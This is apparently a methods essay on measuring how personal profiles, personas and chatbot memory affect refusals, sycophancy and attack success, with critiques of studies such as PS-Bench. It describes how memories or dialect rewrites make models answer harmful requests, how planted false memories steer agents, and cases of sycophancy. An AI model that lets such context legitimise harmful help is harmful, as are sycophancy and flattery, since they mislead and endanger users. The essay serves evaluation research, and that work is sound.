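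The missing match also affects their best-known claim, that writing in a dialect works like a jailbreak. When they rewrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English and also removed the bio, refusals fell sharply compared with standard English prompts that included bios. But standard English without a bio had 95 soft refusals, fewer than the 116 for African American Vernacular English, so removing the bio explains the whole drop for that dialect. Singaporean English had only 16, so it may have had an effect of its own, although the study used just one wording of the instruction in each dialect.

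## Neutral text as a placebo

Comparing matched profiles can show the effect of one fact, but it can't show why adding any profile changes the refusal rate, as Yildirim's ordinary bio did. Explaining that requires a placebo context, which looks like a profile but contains no information about the user.

### What else comes with a profile

Adding a profile changes at least five things besides the information about the user. The input gets longer, and the new text takes up a particular position, such as the system message or the start of the user's message. The text may add a new format, such as a list headed "User memories". It can push the request further from the company's instructions at the top of the input. It often uses a friendly first person ("Hi, I'm Sarah and I love hiking"), which could make the request seem more innocent or more personal.

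No single placebo controls for all five. The table shows what a tester learns by comparing the profile with each of four common kinds.

| Placebo | What the comparison isolates | What else still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts with the same length, position and format | The description of a person | The first-person voice, and the topic of the facts |
| Another user's profile | This user's details as opposed to someone else's | How well each profile fits the request |
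| A bare name, such as "My name is Sarah" | Everything the profile adds to a name | Length, and whatever the name suggests about gender or origin |
| An unrelated conversation as long as the user's history | What the history reveals about the user | The topic and mood of the conversation |

A tester can keep the first-person voice by writing "I read today that Antarctica is the driest continent", but that sentence suggests that the user reads about geography.

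Another user's profile is only a partial placebo. If the users are invented, the model has no way to detect a mismatch and will treat whichever profile it gets as the user's. Comparing the two conditions controls for length, format and voice, but both are personalized. Equal refusal rates could mean that the model ignores profiles or that it refuses more often whenever it has any profile. Distinguishing these explanations requires the anonymous condition, and preferably neutral facts as well.

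### A missing bare name

Most studies with placebos measure something other than refusals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) is an exception, but it lacks the placebo it most needs. Bose gave language models classic psychology experiments, including one in which people divide points between two arbitrary groups and tend to favor their own. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B often declined to divide the points.

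Bose ran the task with no persona and with each of two one-sentence personas in the system message. One described someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the other described someone skeptical and comfortable disagreeing. The groups were either fans of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, as in the original experiment, or invented groups formed by a coin flip. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Each refusal rate comes from 160 runs at temperature 0.7.

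| Task | No persona | Agreeable persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter groups, experiment not named | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Painter groups, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin-flip groups, experiment not named | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin-flip groups, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both personas reduced refusals in every row. Bose describes the refusal rate as 5 to 12 times as high without a persona, but in the last row it is only 2.6 times as high. The two personas are near opposites, so agreeableness is unlikely to explain the reduction. Both give the model an identity and add a sentence to the system message.

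Bose says that testing whether any identity would have this effect requires a persona without personality traits, such as a bare name. That would help, but a name is also extra text. Adding a condition with an impersonal sentence of the same length would separate the effect of identity from the effect of extra text. If the name reduced refusals and the impersonal sentence didn't, identity would be the more likely cause. If both reduced refusals equally, the extra text would be enough to explain the effect.

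These personas also describe the model rather than the user. A model assigned a character may treat the task as role-play and be more willing to take part, but a user's bio gives it no reason to do so. That may be why the effect is the opposite of Yildirim's, where an ordinary user bio made several models refuse more. The result comes from one model and one unusual task, and the 160 runs reuse a small set of items, so they provide less evidence than 160 independent requests would.

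### Unrelated conversations

A chat history can be thousands of words long, so its placebo has to be long too. The most thorough test of this kind measured sycophancy rather than refusals. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim by a fictional user (*From Preference Data to Personalization*). They measured inappropriate agreement, the share of replies that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

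The experiment had 13 conditions. The system message contained a one-paragraph profile of the user, a profile of somebody else, or no profile. Some conditions also had a 32,000-token conversation before the user's message. This was made up of the user's earlier chats, another user's chats, a fixed series of mathematics, science and coding questions, or a mixture. The fixed series served only as a control for length. The table gives the average change from the condition with no added context, in percentage points.

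| Added context | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| User's profile | +6.97 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Science conversation | −1.45 |
| Conversations from a user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| User's profile, then science conversation | +2.42 |
| User's profile, then the user's conversation | +3.53 |

The placebo, a science conversation, had an effect of 1.45 points in the opposite direction from the profile. Together, the profile and the science conversation had an effect of 2.42 points compared with no context, so the profile added 3.87 points (2.42 + 1.45) to the science conversation alone. A tester who didn't measure the science conversation alone would have reported 2.42 points as the profile's effect, which is more than a third too low. Extra text can hide part of the effect of personalization as well as exaggerate it.

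The profile's effect was still smaller with the science conversation (3.87 points) than without it (6.97 points). Distance is one possible reason, since 32,000 tokens separated the profile from the message. But the conversation also made the input longer and changed its subject. Putting the same conversation before the profile would keep the length and subject but remove the distance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that personalized social content causes the increase in inappropriate agreement, since neither another user's profile nor a long technical conversation produced it. The user's own profile did raise it in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). But the researchers wrote each message to draw agreement from a particular user, so the correct profile also fits the message better. A message about a vegan diet makes more sense after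 a vegan's profile than after a butcher's. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the user's identity from the effect of the profile's relevance to the message. A generic request, such as how to reset a router, would fit both profiles equally well.

Another user's conversation, unlike another user's profile, raised agreement. Using another user's conversation as the placebo would therefore have removed part of the effect the tester wanted to measure.

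In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used histories from real people. For two weeks, 38 participants used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens per participant. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice in four conditions: no context, a synthetic conversation, a participant's conversation, and a memory profile condensed from that conversation. They measured how often the advice was overly agreeable, so this is not evidence about refusals either.

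For Llama 4 Scout, agreement rose by 25% with participants' conversations and by 15% with synthetic ones, so about three fifths of the increase appeared without a real user's history. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement rose by 45% with memory profiles and by 9% with synthetic conversations, so much more of the increase could be due to the user's information. The Gemini comparison is less controlled, though, because a memory profile is a summary and differs from a conversation in length and format. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of user context.

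Synthetic placebo conversations made two of the models that Jain and colleagues tested more agreeable, while the other study's science conversation made models slightly less agreeable on average. The studies also used different models and questions, but neither result supports assuming that a long conversation has no effect just because it isn't about the user.

### Harmless memories

A placebo can also be a real fact about the user that shouldn't matter. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one to study when chatbots bring up sensitive history. It pairs each of 2,400 harmless requests, such as one for a quiet Saturday plan, with a history that includes a private disclosure. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how much it uses earlier information that the request neither contains nor asks for.

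The main baseline had no memory at all. Further controls used a single harmless preference, the user's own disclosure alone, or a sensitive memory from a different case. These are the average scores:

| Model | No memory | Harmless preference | User's own disclosure | Another case's sensitive memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 38.3 | 36.6 |
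| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.1 | 1.1 | 47.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 48.6 | 63.0 |

The harmless preference scored almost the same as no memory, so merely having a memory in the input doesn't explain the high scores for sensitive memories. The preference is a good placebo for testing the effect of sensitivity, but not the effect of personalization in general, because it is still information about the user.

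The result also doesn't apply to refusals. The scores are low partly because a model with no memory has no history to bring up, and because the scoring rules allow ordinary uses of a preference. Neither reason would keep refusal rates low. A model could refuse more requests after reading that the user likes tea, and this score wouldn't show it.

Sensitive memories from another case scored nearly as high as the user's own for Claude, and higher for DeepSeek and Qwen. They would make a poor placebo for the effect of sensitive content because they are sensitive too. Xu and colleagues caution that content, relevance and presentation all vary across these controls, so the scores don't isolate the effect of each.

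### Neutral examples with very different results

Attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is closer to refusal than sycophancy is. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) measured how attack success changes when a model takes on one of 25 personalities. One method put a description of about 50 words in the system message. Another added five harmless example exchanges ("exemplars") written in that personality's style.

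A control on Llama 3.1 8B measured the effect of exemplars by themselves, using five neutral exchanges and no personality description. Filling all 25 personality slots this way produced 30,000 answers to harmful requests. Attack success was 2.8%, compared with a baseline of 3.3%. It was 17.3% with personality descriptions alone and 5.9% with descriptions and exemplars together.

The drop from 3.3% to 2.8% is weak evidence that harmless exchanges make the model safer, though Li and colleagues take it as confirmation. If the baseline used about 400 different requests, as each slot did, its standard error would be about 0.9 points, larger than the drop. The baseline may also have included personality text. Its 3.3% equals the rate with the researchers' reference personality, a description of someone moderate in every trait, so the two figures may come from the same runs.

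Results also varied widely between slots. According to the paper's text, attack success ranged from 0.6% to 9.1% across slots that supposedly had no personality content, and one table lists a slot at 0.5%. Chance can't explain this range, because with 400 requests and an average of 2.8%, it would typically move a slot's rate by about 0.8 points. The model ran at temperature 0, so 25 copies of the same input wouldn't produce such a range either, and the input must have differed between slots.

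Li and colleagues conclude that even neutral exemplars carry signals of personality. In support, they point out that the slots ranked in much the same order as the full personalities. These are the four that they compared side by side:

| Personality | Description only | Neutral exemplars in its slot |
|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 9.1% |
| Mix of narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy | 31.3% | 7.8% |
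| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Moderate in every trait | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Alternatively, the wording of the exemplars may have produced the differences without conveying any personality. One set might have contained longer answers, more polite refusals or a topic closer to the harmful requests. Such differences could easily produce a wide range of rates, but they don't explain the order as well. Four unrelated rates would match the order in the first column only one time in 24, so something connected with each personality probably remained in its slot. For example, if someone wrote the neutral exchanges by editing the originals, a careless character's casual tone could have survived. Leftover text from the original condition could have the same effect.

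A better control would use exemplars written with no personality in mind and assign them to the slots at random. If the rates still varied widely but in a new order, wording would be the cause. If they became nearly equal, the original exemplars probably weren't neutral.

A tester who used only one of these slots as a placebo could have concluded that neutral text nearly triples attack success (the 9.1% slot) or that it cuts attack success by about four fifths (the 0.6% slot).

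### Whether any text is neutral

These results support a more general objection to text placebos. Unlike a sugar pill, which has no active ingredient, every sentence has a meaning that a model may respond to. Part of the apparent effect of a profile could therefore come from the text chosen for comparison.

Even legal boilerplate can affect a model's behavior. *FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) had models trade in a simulated stock market for 200 days under instructions such as protecting the client's capital, and tested whether repeating the instruction every day kept them closer to it. The placebo was a notice of similar length in the same position, which said that the simulation was for research and that "All portfolio values are hypothetical." The outcome was the gap between the share of money held in cash and a target, so the test did not measure refusals.

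In 15 matched runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was slightly larger with the placebo notice than with no repeated text (p = 0.041). For a balanced trading profile, the average gap was 0.409 with no repeated text, 0.454 with the notice and 0.394 with the instruction. The notice therefore changed the average gap three times as much as the instruction did. Safder and colleagues describe the instruction's effects as an order of magnitude larger than the notice's. That holds for the aggressive profile, but for the cautious one the instruction's effect was only about four times as large.

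The notice may have mattered because it stated that no real money was at stake. In a refusal test, a similar notice could distort the results more, since a model may answer a dangerous question more readily if the situation appears hypothetical.

The same kind of added text can also raise refusals for some requests and lower them for others. In Bose's test without a persona, naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% for the painter groups and lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% for the coin-flip groups. Bose suggests that the name made clear that the coin-flip task was a harmless exercise. A placebo that doesn't affect refusals for one set of requests may therefore affect them for another.

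A tester can respond to the objection by using several different placebos. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the refusal rate in the anonymous condition, *f* the effect of the profile's form (its length, position and so on), and *u* the effect of what it says about the user. Placebo *k* has the same form but an accidental effect *e<sub>k</sub>* from its own content. If the effects simply add up, then

$$r_{\text{profile}}-r_k=(r_0+f+u)-(r_0+f+e_k)=u-e_k$$

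With one placebo, the tester can't separate *u* from the placebo's accidental effect, *e<sub>k</sub>*. With several, *u* must lie between the smallest and largest differences if at least one placebo's accidental effect is zero or positive and at least one is zero or negative.

The invented chatbot from the beginning refused 34 of 100 requests with the profile and 33 with a placebo, so the effect of the profile's content seemed to be one point. If two more placebos gave 31 and 36 refusals, the estimates would be +3 and −2, and the tester could no longer tell whether the profile's content raised or lowered refusals.

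The range's reliability depends on how varied the placebos are. If each is equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others, the chance that all *K* err in the same direction is 2<sup>1−*K*</sup>, which is 25% for three placebos and about 6% for five. Five paragraphs from the same encyclopedia aren't independent, though, since all of them might make the conversation seem more academic and shift the refusal rate in the same direction.

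Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used several placebos in a study of how models represent truth internally. They gave models 32 questions and answers about the life of a historical figure such as Charles Darwin. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, then scored how strongly the model treated various statements as true. The outcome, which again was not refusal, was how much higher the probe scored false claims the figure would have believed than other false claims. The placebos were facts about other historical figures and two sets of general facts of similar length.

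| Text before the statements | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the figure | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts about other figures | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| General facts copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| General facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

On Qwen, the two sets of general facts differed by about 2 points, more than the entire effect of the facts about the figure. An experiment with only one of these placebos would not have revealed this difference. Subtracting each placebo puts the effect of the figure's facts between 0.21 and 0.55 for Llama and between 1.34 and 3.42 for Qwen. All six differences are positive, which is good evidence that the right biography matters, but the size of the effect remains uncertain by a factor of more than two for both models.

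The general facts and the other figures' biographies also control for different things. For Llama, the difference of roughly 0.3 between them suggests that reading about any historical people has some effect, and that the further 0.21 comes from reading about the right figure. Averaging all the placebos together would hide this. A refusal study could likewise report each placebo's result separately, along with the full range.

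Trying out many texts and keeping one that leaves the refusal rate unchanged doesn't solve the problem. If the anonymous chatbot refuses 30 requests and the tester picks a paragraph because it also gives 30, the tester will then attribute the profile's whole effect to its content, even if most other paragraphs of that length would have raised refusals too. It is safer to choose the placebos before seeing any refusals and to keep all of them in the results.

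## Switching memory off in research assistants

Researchers chose the extra text in the placebo experiments, whereas in an assistant with memory, software chooses it separately for each request. The usual test is to switch memory off and resend the same requests, but the result depends on which part of the memory system the tester switches off.

### The memory pipeline

A memory system writes notes about a conversation, stores them, retrieves some of them when a new request arrives, and inserts those into the model's input.

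| Stage | What the software does | What happens if a tester switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Turns conversations into notes | New conversations leave no notes, but old notes still reach the model |
| Store | Merges, corrects and deletes notes | Duplicate and outdated notes pile up and can still reach the model |
| Retrieve | Picks the notes that seem relevant to a request | Either no notes reach the model or the same ones do every time |
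| Insert | Adds the chosen notes to the model's input | The model sees only the request, though the notes still exist |

To create the anonymous condition, the tester has to stop all notes from reaching the model. Editing the store often doesn't affect a given answer, because a note matters only if the software retrieves it. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports that 52.2% of its random changes to a store left the retrieved text unchanged.

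When memory is switched off, everything else has to stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a comparison with and without memory doesn't isolate the effect of memory if the prompt, the limit on text length or the scoring also changes. It recommends testing at least three memory conditions, because an improvement might come from any useful text carried over from an earlier attempt.

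### PS-Bench

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* applies the on-off comparison to harmful requests. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, has 750 requests, with 50 about privacy and 100 in each of seven other categories (hate speech, self-harm, medical, financial, abuse, unethical behavior and sexual content). The user histories came from ten users in LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversations. Five memory frameworks turned these histories into notes and supplied three notes with each request to five models, which newer ones have since replaced. The memory-free condition used the same prompt template without the user's information, so the template's instruction to reply in a "natural, spoken tone" can't explain the difference between the two conditions.

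The outcome measured was attack success. The judge counted an answer as harmful only if it complied with the request and gave usable details. A vague answer therefore counted as safe even if the model didn't refuse, so the results don't convert directly into refusal rates. The judge agreed with people on 96.3% of 160 answers.

| Model | No memory | Framework with the smallest rise | Framework with the largest rise |
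|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.50% | 24.51% (A-Mem) | 29.33% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.13% | 26.79% (Mem0) | 29.66% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.75% | 19.89% (Mem0) | 24.91% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.63% | 13.95% (Mem0) | 22.23% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 21.41% (Mem0) | 30.93% (LDAgent) |

Average attack success rose in all 25 combinations of model and framework. The reported increases of 15.8% to 243.7% are relative. In percentage points, the smallest increase is 3.7 (23.13% to 26.79%) and the largest is 21.9 (9.00% to 30.93%). The largest is about 15 times the smallest in relative terms but six times in points. The two measures can also rank combinations differently. Qwen3-8B with A-Mem has a larger relative increase than GPT-4o with MemU (157.6% against 102.3%) but a smaller one in points (13.6 against 14.8).

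The averages also hide some decreases in attack success rate. On requests about abuse, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 52.0% without memory and lower with four of the five frameworks.

The researchers call their explanation intent legitimation, meaning that harmless memories make a harmful request seem justified. In their example, memories of hiking led a model to treat a malicious request as a question about campfires. They also suggest that detailed memories have a larger effect than abstract ones, since Mem0, which stores more abstract notes, usually had the smallest effect. But for GPT-4o, A-Mem had the smallest effect, even though they describe it as storing detailed memories.

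The paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals. All the memory-free percentages are whole numbers in the categories with 100 requests and even numbers in the one with 50, as they would be with one answer per request. If so, each memory-free average is based on 750 answers, and each average with memory, which covers ten users, is based on 7,500. Sampling noise in GPT-4o-mini's memory-free average would then have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. The model's smallest increase, 3.7 points, is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the largest certainly isn't. But all five frameworks are compared with the same memory-free run, so an unusually low result in that run would exaggerate all five increases. An appendix table gives GPT-4o-mini's memory-free rate as 19.00% instead of 23.13%. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than the smallest increase.

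Other on-off tests had similar results. Attacks succeeded substantially less often when *MemEvoBench* (2026) removed its memories. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of sycophancy, switching memory off reduced failures, but the failure rate was still about 30%.

### Memories on the same theme as the request

To test whether the content of the memories mattered, the PS-Bench researchers kept the harmful requests the same and added conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money troubles and loneliness. They picked two suitable users for each theme and wrote five harmless conversations per user with the help of a language model.

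According to the paper, attack success rose mainly when the memories' theme matched the category of the request, and otherwise stayed level or fell. This is evidence that length alone does not explain the rise, because three memories about money troubles are about as long as three about loneliness.

However, the published averages suggest a less selective effect. For GPT-4o with LDAgent, the attack success rate on financial requests was 5.0% without memory and averaged 19.5% with themed histories. If the five themes were weighted equally and only money troubles had an effect, the rate with that theme would have to be about 78%. It is more likely that unrelated themes also raised the rate. With the users' ordinary histories, it was 23.2%, higher than the themed average.

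The themed results are also compared with having no memory at all, which is the wrong baseline for this question. Comparing them with the same users' ordinary memories would show what the theme adds. Going from ordinary to themed histories changed LDAgent's available averages little, by −0.9 to +0.6 points across three models. A-Mem's averages rose by 2.2 to 4.0 points, but mostly because of the privacy category. Nearly all the privacy figures in the themed results are identical to those from a separate test, in which the researchers had planted names, addresses and phone numbers in the histories, so the themes may have had little to do with that increase.

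Another appendix test varied the number of memories for GPT-4o-mini. With LDAgent, attack success was 25.05% with one memory, 28.05% with three, 30.16% with five and 31.18% with ten. It also rose steadily with MemOS. Since a retrieval system normally picks the most relevant memories first, the later ones probably had less to do with the request, yet they still raised attack success. Adding a description of the user's personality to three memories raised attack success by 5.6 points for LDAgent and 6.7 for MemOS. The length of the added text may explain part of these increases, but the theme results make it unlikely that length explains everything.

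### Requests written for a particular user

A further 1,986 harmful requests fit the lives of particular users. One asked how to rewire a pottery kiln so that it could melt identifying marks off metal. Each request ran with and without memory, so together with the standard requests they form a two-by-two design. These are the attack success rates with MemOS:

| Model | Requests | No memory | With memory | Effect of memory |
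|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Standard | 11.75% | 23.18% | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Written for the user | 11.35% | 29.26% | +17.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Standard | 23.13% | 28.73% | +5.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Written for the user | 28.44% | 31.82% | +3.4 points |

When Qwen had no memory, the personal requests were no more successful than the standard ones, but memory had a 6.5-point larger effect on the personal requests. The researchers conclude that personal requests aren't especially dangerous by themselves but become so when the model also has the user's memories.

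GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this conclusion. Without memory, its success rate was already 5.3 points higher on the personal requests than on the standard ones, a difference almost as large as memory's effect on the standard requests. Memory had a smaller effect on the personal requests than on the standard ones. The extra effect of memory on personal requests was about 2 points for Qwen with each of the other two frameworks tested, and less than 1 point for GPT-4o-mini. The main text features the Qwen and MemOS result, the largest of the six.

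The personal requests also differ from the standard ones in subject as well as wording, because a language model wrote them from summaries of each user's history, with instructions to hide the harmful purpose. Comparing the same requests with and without memory avoids this problem, but comparing users doesn't. With MemOS, attacks on Qwen succeeded 40.82% of the time for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends, and 15.93% for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines. Without memory, the rates were already 15.82% for Deborah's requests and 6.59% for Evan's, so some of the gap comes from the requests.

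### What PS-Bench doesn't control for

PS-Bench has no condition with irrelevant memories, so it can't separate the effect of the user's information from the effect of having any three notes. The paper's examples suggest that many of the retrieved notes were irrelevant. For a request about self-harm, LDAgent supplied notes about wine tasting, fishing and jewelry, and one of Mem0's three notes was "Learned lots of techniques". In the kiln example, the model began to help after receiving memories of hiking, biking and camping, none of which explains why the user would want to rewire a kiln.

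Placebos like those in the earlier experiments, such as another user's memories or a harmless preference, would help here. Drawing three memories at random from the same user's store would keep the user the same while testing whether the memories' relevance matters.

The paper also looks for intent legitimation inside Qwen3-8B. When memories accompanied a harmful request, the model's internal activity moved closer to the pattern for harmless requests. This is consistent with intent legitimation, but adding any harmless text might have the same effect. Distinguishing the two would require a placebo.

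The proposed fix raises a similar problem. A model first picks out memories that might make the request seem justified, then writes a reminder not to use them that way. For GPT-4o-mini with MemOS, the reminder lowered attack success from 28.73% to 19.63%. With MemU, it fell to 19.40%. Both rates are below the 23.13% measured without memory, so the reminder probably adds general caution rather than merely undoing the effect of memory.

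The results for abuse support this. MemOS lowered the attack success rate for these requests on GPT-4o-mini from 52.0% to 47.2%, so there was no overall increase for the reminder to undo. The reminder still lowered the rate further, to 37.8%. The instructions for writing the reminder also cover much more than memory, requiring it to call for refusal in many situations, including when a user expresses psychological distress.

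The researchers take the reminder's success as evidence that intent legitimation is a major cause of the increase. They can't conclude this without testing a similar reminder in the memory-free condition. If that reminder also lowered attack success by nine points, the original result would not be evidence about memory. Testing the reminder on harmless requests would also show how much over-refusal it causes.

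### Changing one stage at a time

Switching off the whole memory system doesn't show whether a change came from writing memories or acting on them. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), harmless interactions led to failures at both stages. For example, a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking.

In *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that let them vary one stage while holding the others fixed. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, and measured how often false information planted in an earlier conversation changed an agent's later decision. This is a different outcome from refusal.

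Their retrieval test includes the control that PS-Bench lacks. The model always received five memories, and an irrelevant one replaced the false one when it was absent, so only the content of the memories changed. Raising the chance of retrieving the relevant memories, true and false alike, increased attack success from roughly 5–18% to 34–64%, depending on the dataset and type of attack.

The other stages behaved differently. Attack success generally stayed below 10% when the system saved less than half of each conversation, but was 37% to 64% when it saved everything. Changing how the system handled conflicting or untrusted notes shifted attack success by up to 62 points, with little effect on correct answers. When Zang and colleagues turned on this management stage in four existing products, including Mem0 and A-Mem, attack success fell by 10.6 to 24.8 points. A result for Mem0 can therefore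 depend heavily on its settings.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how risk grows as an assistant accumulates memories. A simple plot of unsafe answers over time can mislead. When they ran agents on 1,867 emails from an Enron mailbox, even an agent without memory accumulated violations, and the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

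To separate the effects of memory from those of prompt variation, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different points and sent the same test messages to each copy and to a version without memory. The copies were read-only, which matters for refusal tests too, because the assistant could otherwise save the first harmful request and retrieve it while answering the second. In most of the eight designs tested, unsafe answers caused by memory became more common as memory grew, even though the messages stayed the same. Shuffling the earlier interactions changed the size of the increase for some designs but didn't remove it, so the content of the memories mattered more than their order.

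Their measure would need to be adapted for refusals. It counts an unsafe answer as memory-induced only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content can be traced to a memory. Tracing helps exclude changes that happen by chance, but a refusal often contains nothing to trace. The measure also ignores cases in which memory made an unsafe answer safe, so it can't show memory's net effect.

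### Changing one memory

A tester may want to know whether one particular note, such as a diagnosis, affects refusals. The obvious test is to delete it, but the result then depends partly on how often the software would have retrieved it. For a note *m* and a request *i*, Behnam and Wang write the effect of storing the note as

$$U_i(m)=P_i(m\text{ is retrieved})\times E_i(m)$$

where *E<sub>i</sub>(m)* is the effect of having the note in the model's input. They derived this for accuracy on tasks, but it works for refusals as well. Suppose the software retrieves the diagnosis for 20% of requests, and it raises the refusal rate on those requests by 10 points. Deleting it would lower the overall refusal rate by only 2 points. The 2 points describe the assistant as a whole, while the 10 points describe how the model reacts to the diagnosis. If the software never retrieves the note, deleting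 it will have no effect, however strongly the model would have reacted.

To measure the model's reaction directly, Behnam and Wang control retrieval. In one condition they insert the note in place of the lowest-ranked memory, and in the other they remove the note and fill the gap with the next memory in the ranking. This keeps the number of memories fixed. The test compares the note with its replacement, though, so it may find no difference if the next memory is about the same illness.

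Duplicates cause the same problem when a tester deletes a note. *MeClear* (2026) shows that removing one harmful note can have no effect if a second one has the same content. A tester who deletes "has depression" but leaves "takes antidepressants" may wrongly conclude that the illness doesn't matter. Deleting all the related notes would avoid this.

Existing logs can't replace these experiments if the assistant always retrieves the same number of memories. Suppose the refusal rate with a set *S* of three memories is

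$$r(S)=m_0+\sum_{j\in S}a_j$$

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the rate without memories and *a<sub>j</sub>* is the effect of memory *j*. Adding one point to every *a<sub>j</sub>* and subtracting three from *m*<sub>0</sub> leaves every predicted refusal rate unchanged. The log can show that one memory raises refusals more than another, but not whether either of them raises refusals at all. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that collecting more conversations doesn't help, even if the memories affect each other. Varying the number of retrieved memories can help, and runs without memory measure *m*<sub>0</sub> directly. Even then, this formula would divide any effect of merely having a memory section among the three memories.

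### Fixing retrieval and varying the contents

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a framework for auditing AI agents. TRACE divides memory into contents, retrieval, representation (how memories appear as text) and delivery (where they enter the input). A researcher can change each of these separately. The software also records exactly what the model received, so a tester can check whether a memory reached the model, which the answer alone doesn't show.

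The first experiment varied only the contents of memory. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each model had either no memory or one of nine short memories, always placed just before the question. The search results were fixed. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for 3,000 answers, and matched each answer with memory to one without it. The runs were in random order, so a model update partway through was unlikely to affect one condition more than another.

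The experiment measured which sources the models cited, so its results aren't evidence about refusals. Naming a publisher that the user liked raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the political balance of those sources to the right by 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The placebo memory was "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." It had no detectable effect on any of the five outcomes when averaged over the six models. The Republican memory still shifted the balance by 0.110 when compared with the placebo instead of no memory, which is good evidence that its content mattered.

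The average hides a surprising result for Claude Opus 5.5, whose sources shifted to the right by 0.133 with the houseplant memory but by only 0.073 with the Republican memory. The houseplant result had a p-value of 0.018 before correction for multiple tests, but across 30 placebo comparisons (six models and five outcomes), one or two results below 0.05 would be expected by chance. Still, a claim about a single model needs a placebo result for that model, with enough runs to tell a real effect from noise.

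## Testing memory and custom instructions in deployed chatbots

In most memory experiments so far, researchers could control which notes reached the model. An outsider testing ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can use only the settings available to every user. Those settings are enough for a good on-off test, but each one removes a different mix of personalization, and some also change what the chatbot can do.

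### What each setting removes

ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, which are individual details, and on information from past chats. Some accounts have a switch for each, but according to OpenAI, turning off saved memories also turns off past chats, so a tester can't study past chats alone. Other accounts may lack the separate switch for past chats. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a user complains that it has disappeared.

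Claude has separate switches for memory and for searching past chats. In Gemini, a setting called Personal Intelligence covers past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps. Declining it may not stop Gemini from using past chats. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that the use of past chats has its own switch, which is on by default even for people who tap "Not now".

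All three chatbots also offer private chats, described in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. The table compares the main options.

| Setting | What it removes | What can still affect the reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, past chats off | Information from past chats | Saved memories, custom instructions |
| ChatGPT, saved memories off | Saved memories, information from past chats | Custom instructions |
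| ChatGPT, unpersonalized temporary chat | Memory, custom instructions, plugins | Safety notes from earlier chats |
| Claude, memory paused | Saved memory | Personal preferences, styles, searches of past chats |
| Claude, incognito chat | Saved memory | Personal preferences, styles |
| Gemini, Personal Intelligence off for one chat | Past chats, instructions, connected apps | Earlier messages in the same chat, location |
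| Gemini, temporary chat | Personalized responses, connected apps | Location |

The model receives a user's standing instructions in Claude's incognito chats but not in ChatGPT's unpersonalized private chats, so the same test would measure different things in the two products.

Private chats can also have fewer tools. In the newest version of Claude, incognito chats can't create files or run code. If a user asks for a spreadsheet and Claude replies that it can't make one, a judge might count the reply as a refusal, and removing memory would then seem to make Claude more cautious. Testing with requests that need no tools avoids this problem.

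Signing out to create an anonymous condition changes more than personalization. People who use Gemini without signing in can't upload files or choose the model, so a tester could end up comparing two models.

### What the settings leave in place

Even with all personalization turned off, the app may still have information about the user. Gemini may use the user's general location, and ChatGPT's features depend on the user's plan. The app can also send a worrying message to a different model or filter, regardless of the memory settings.

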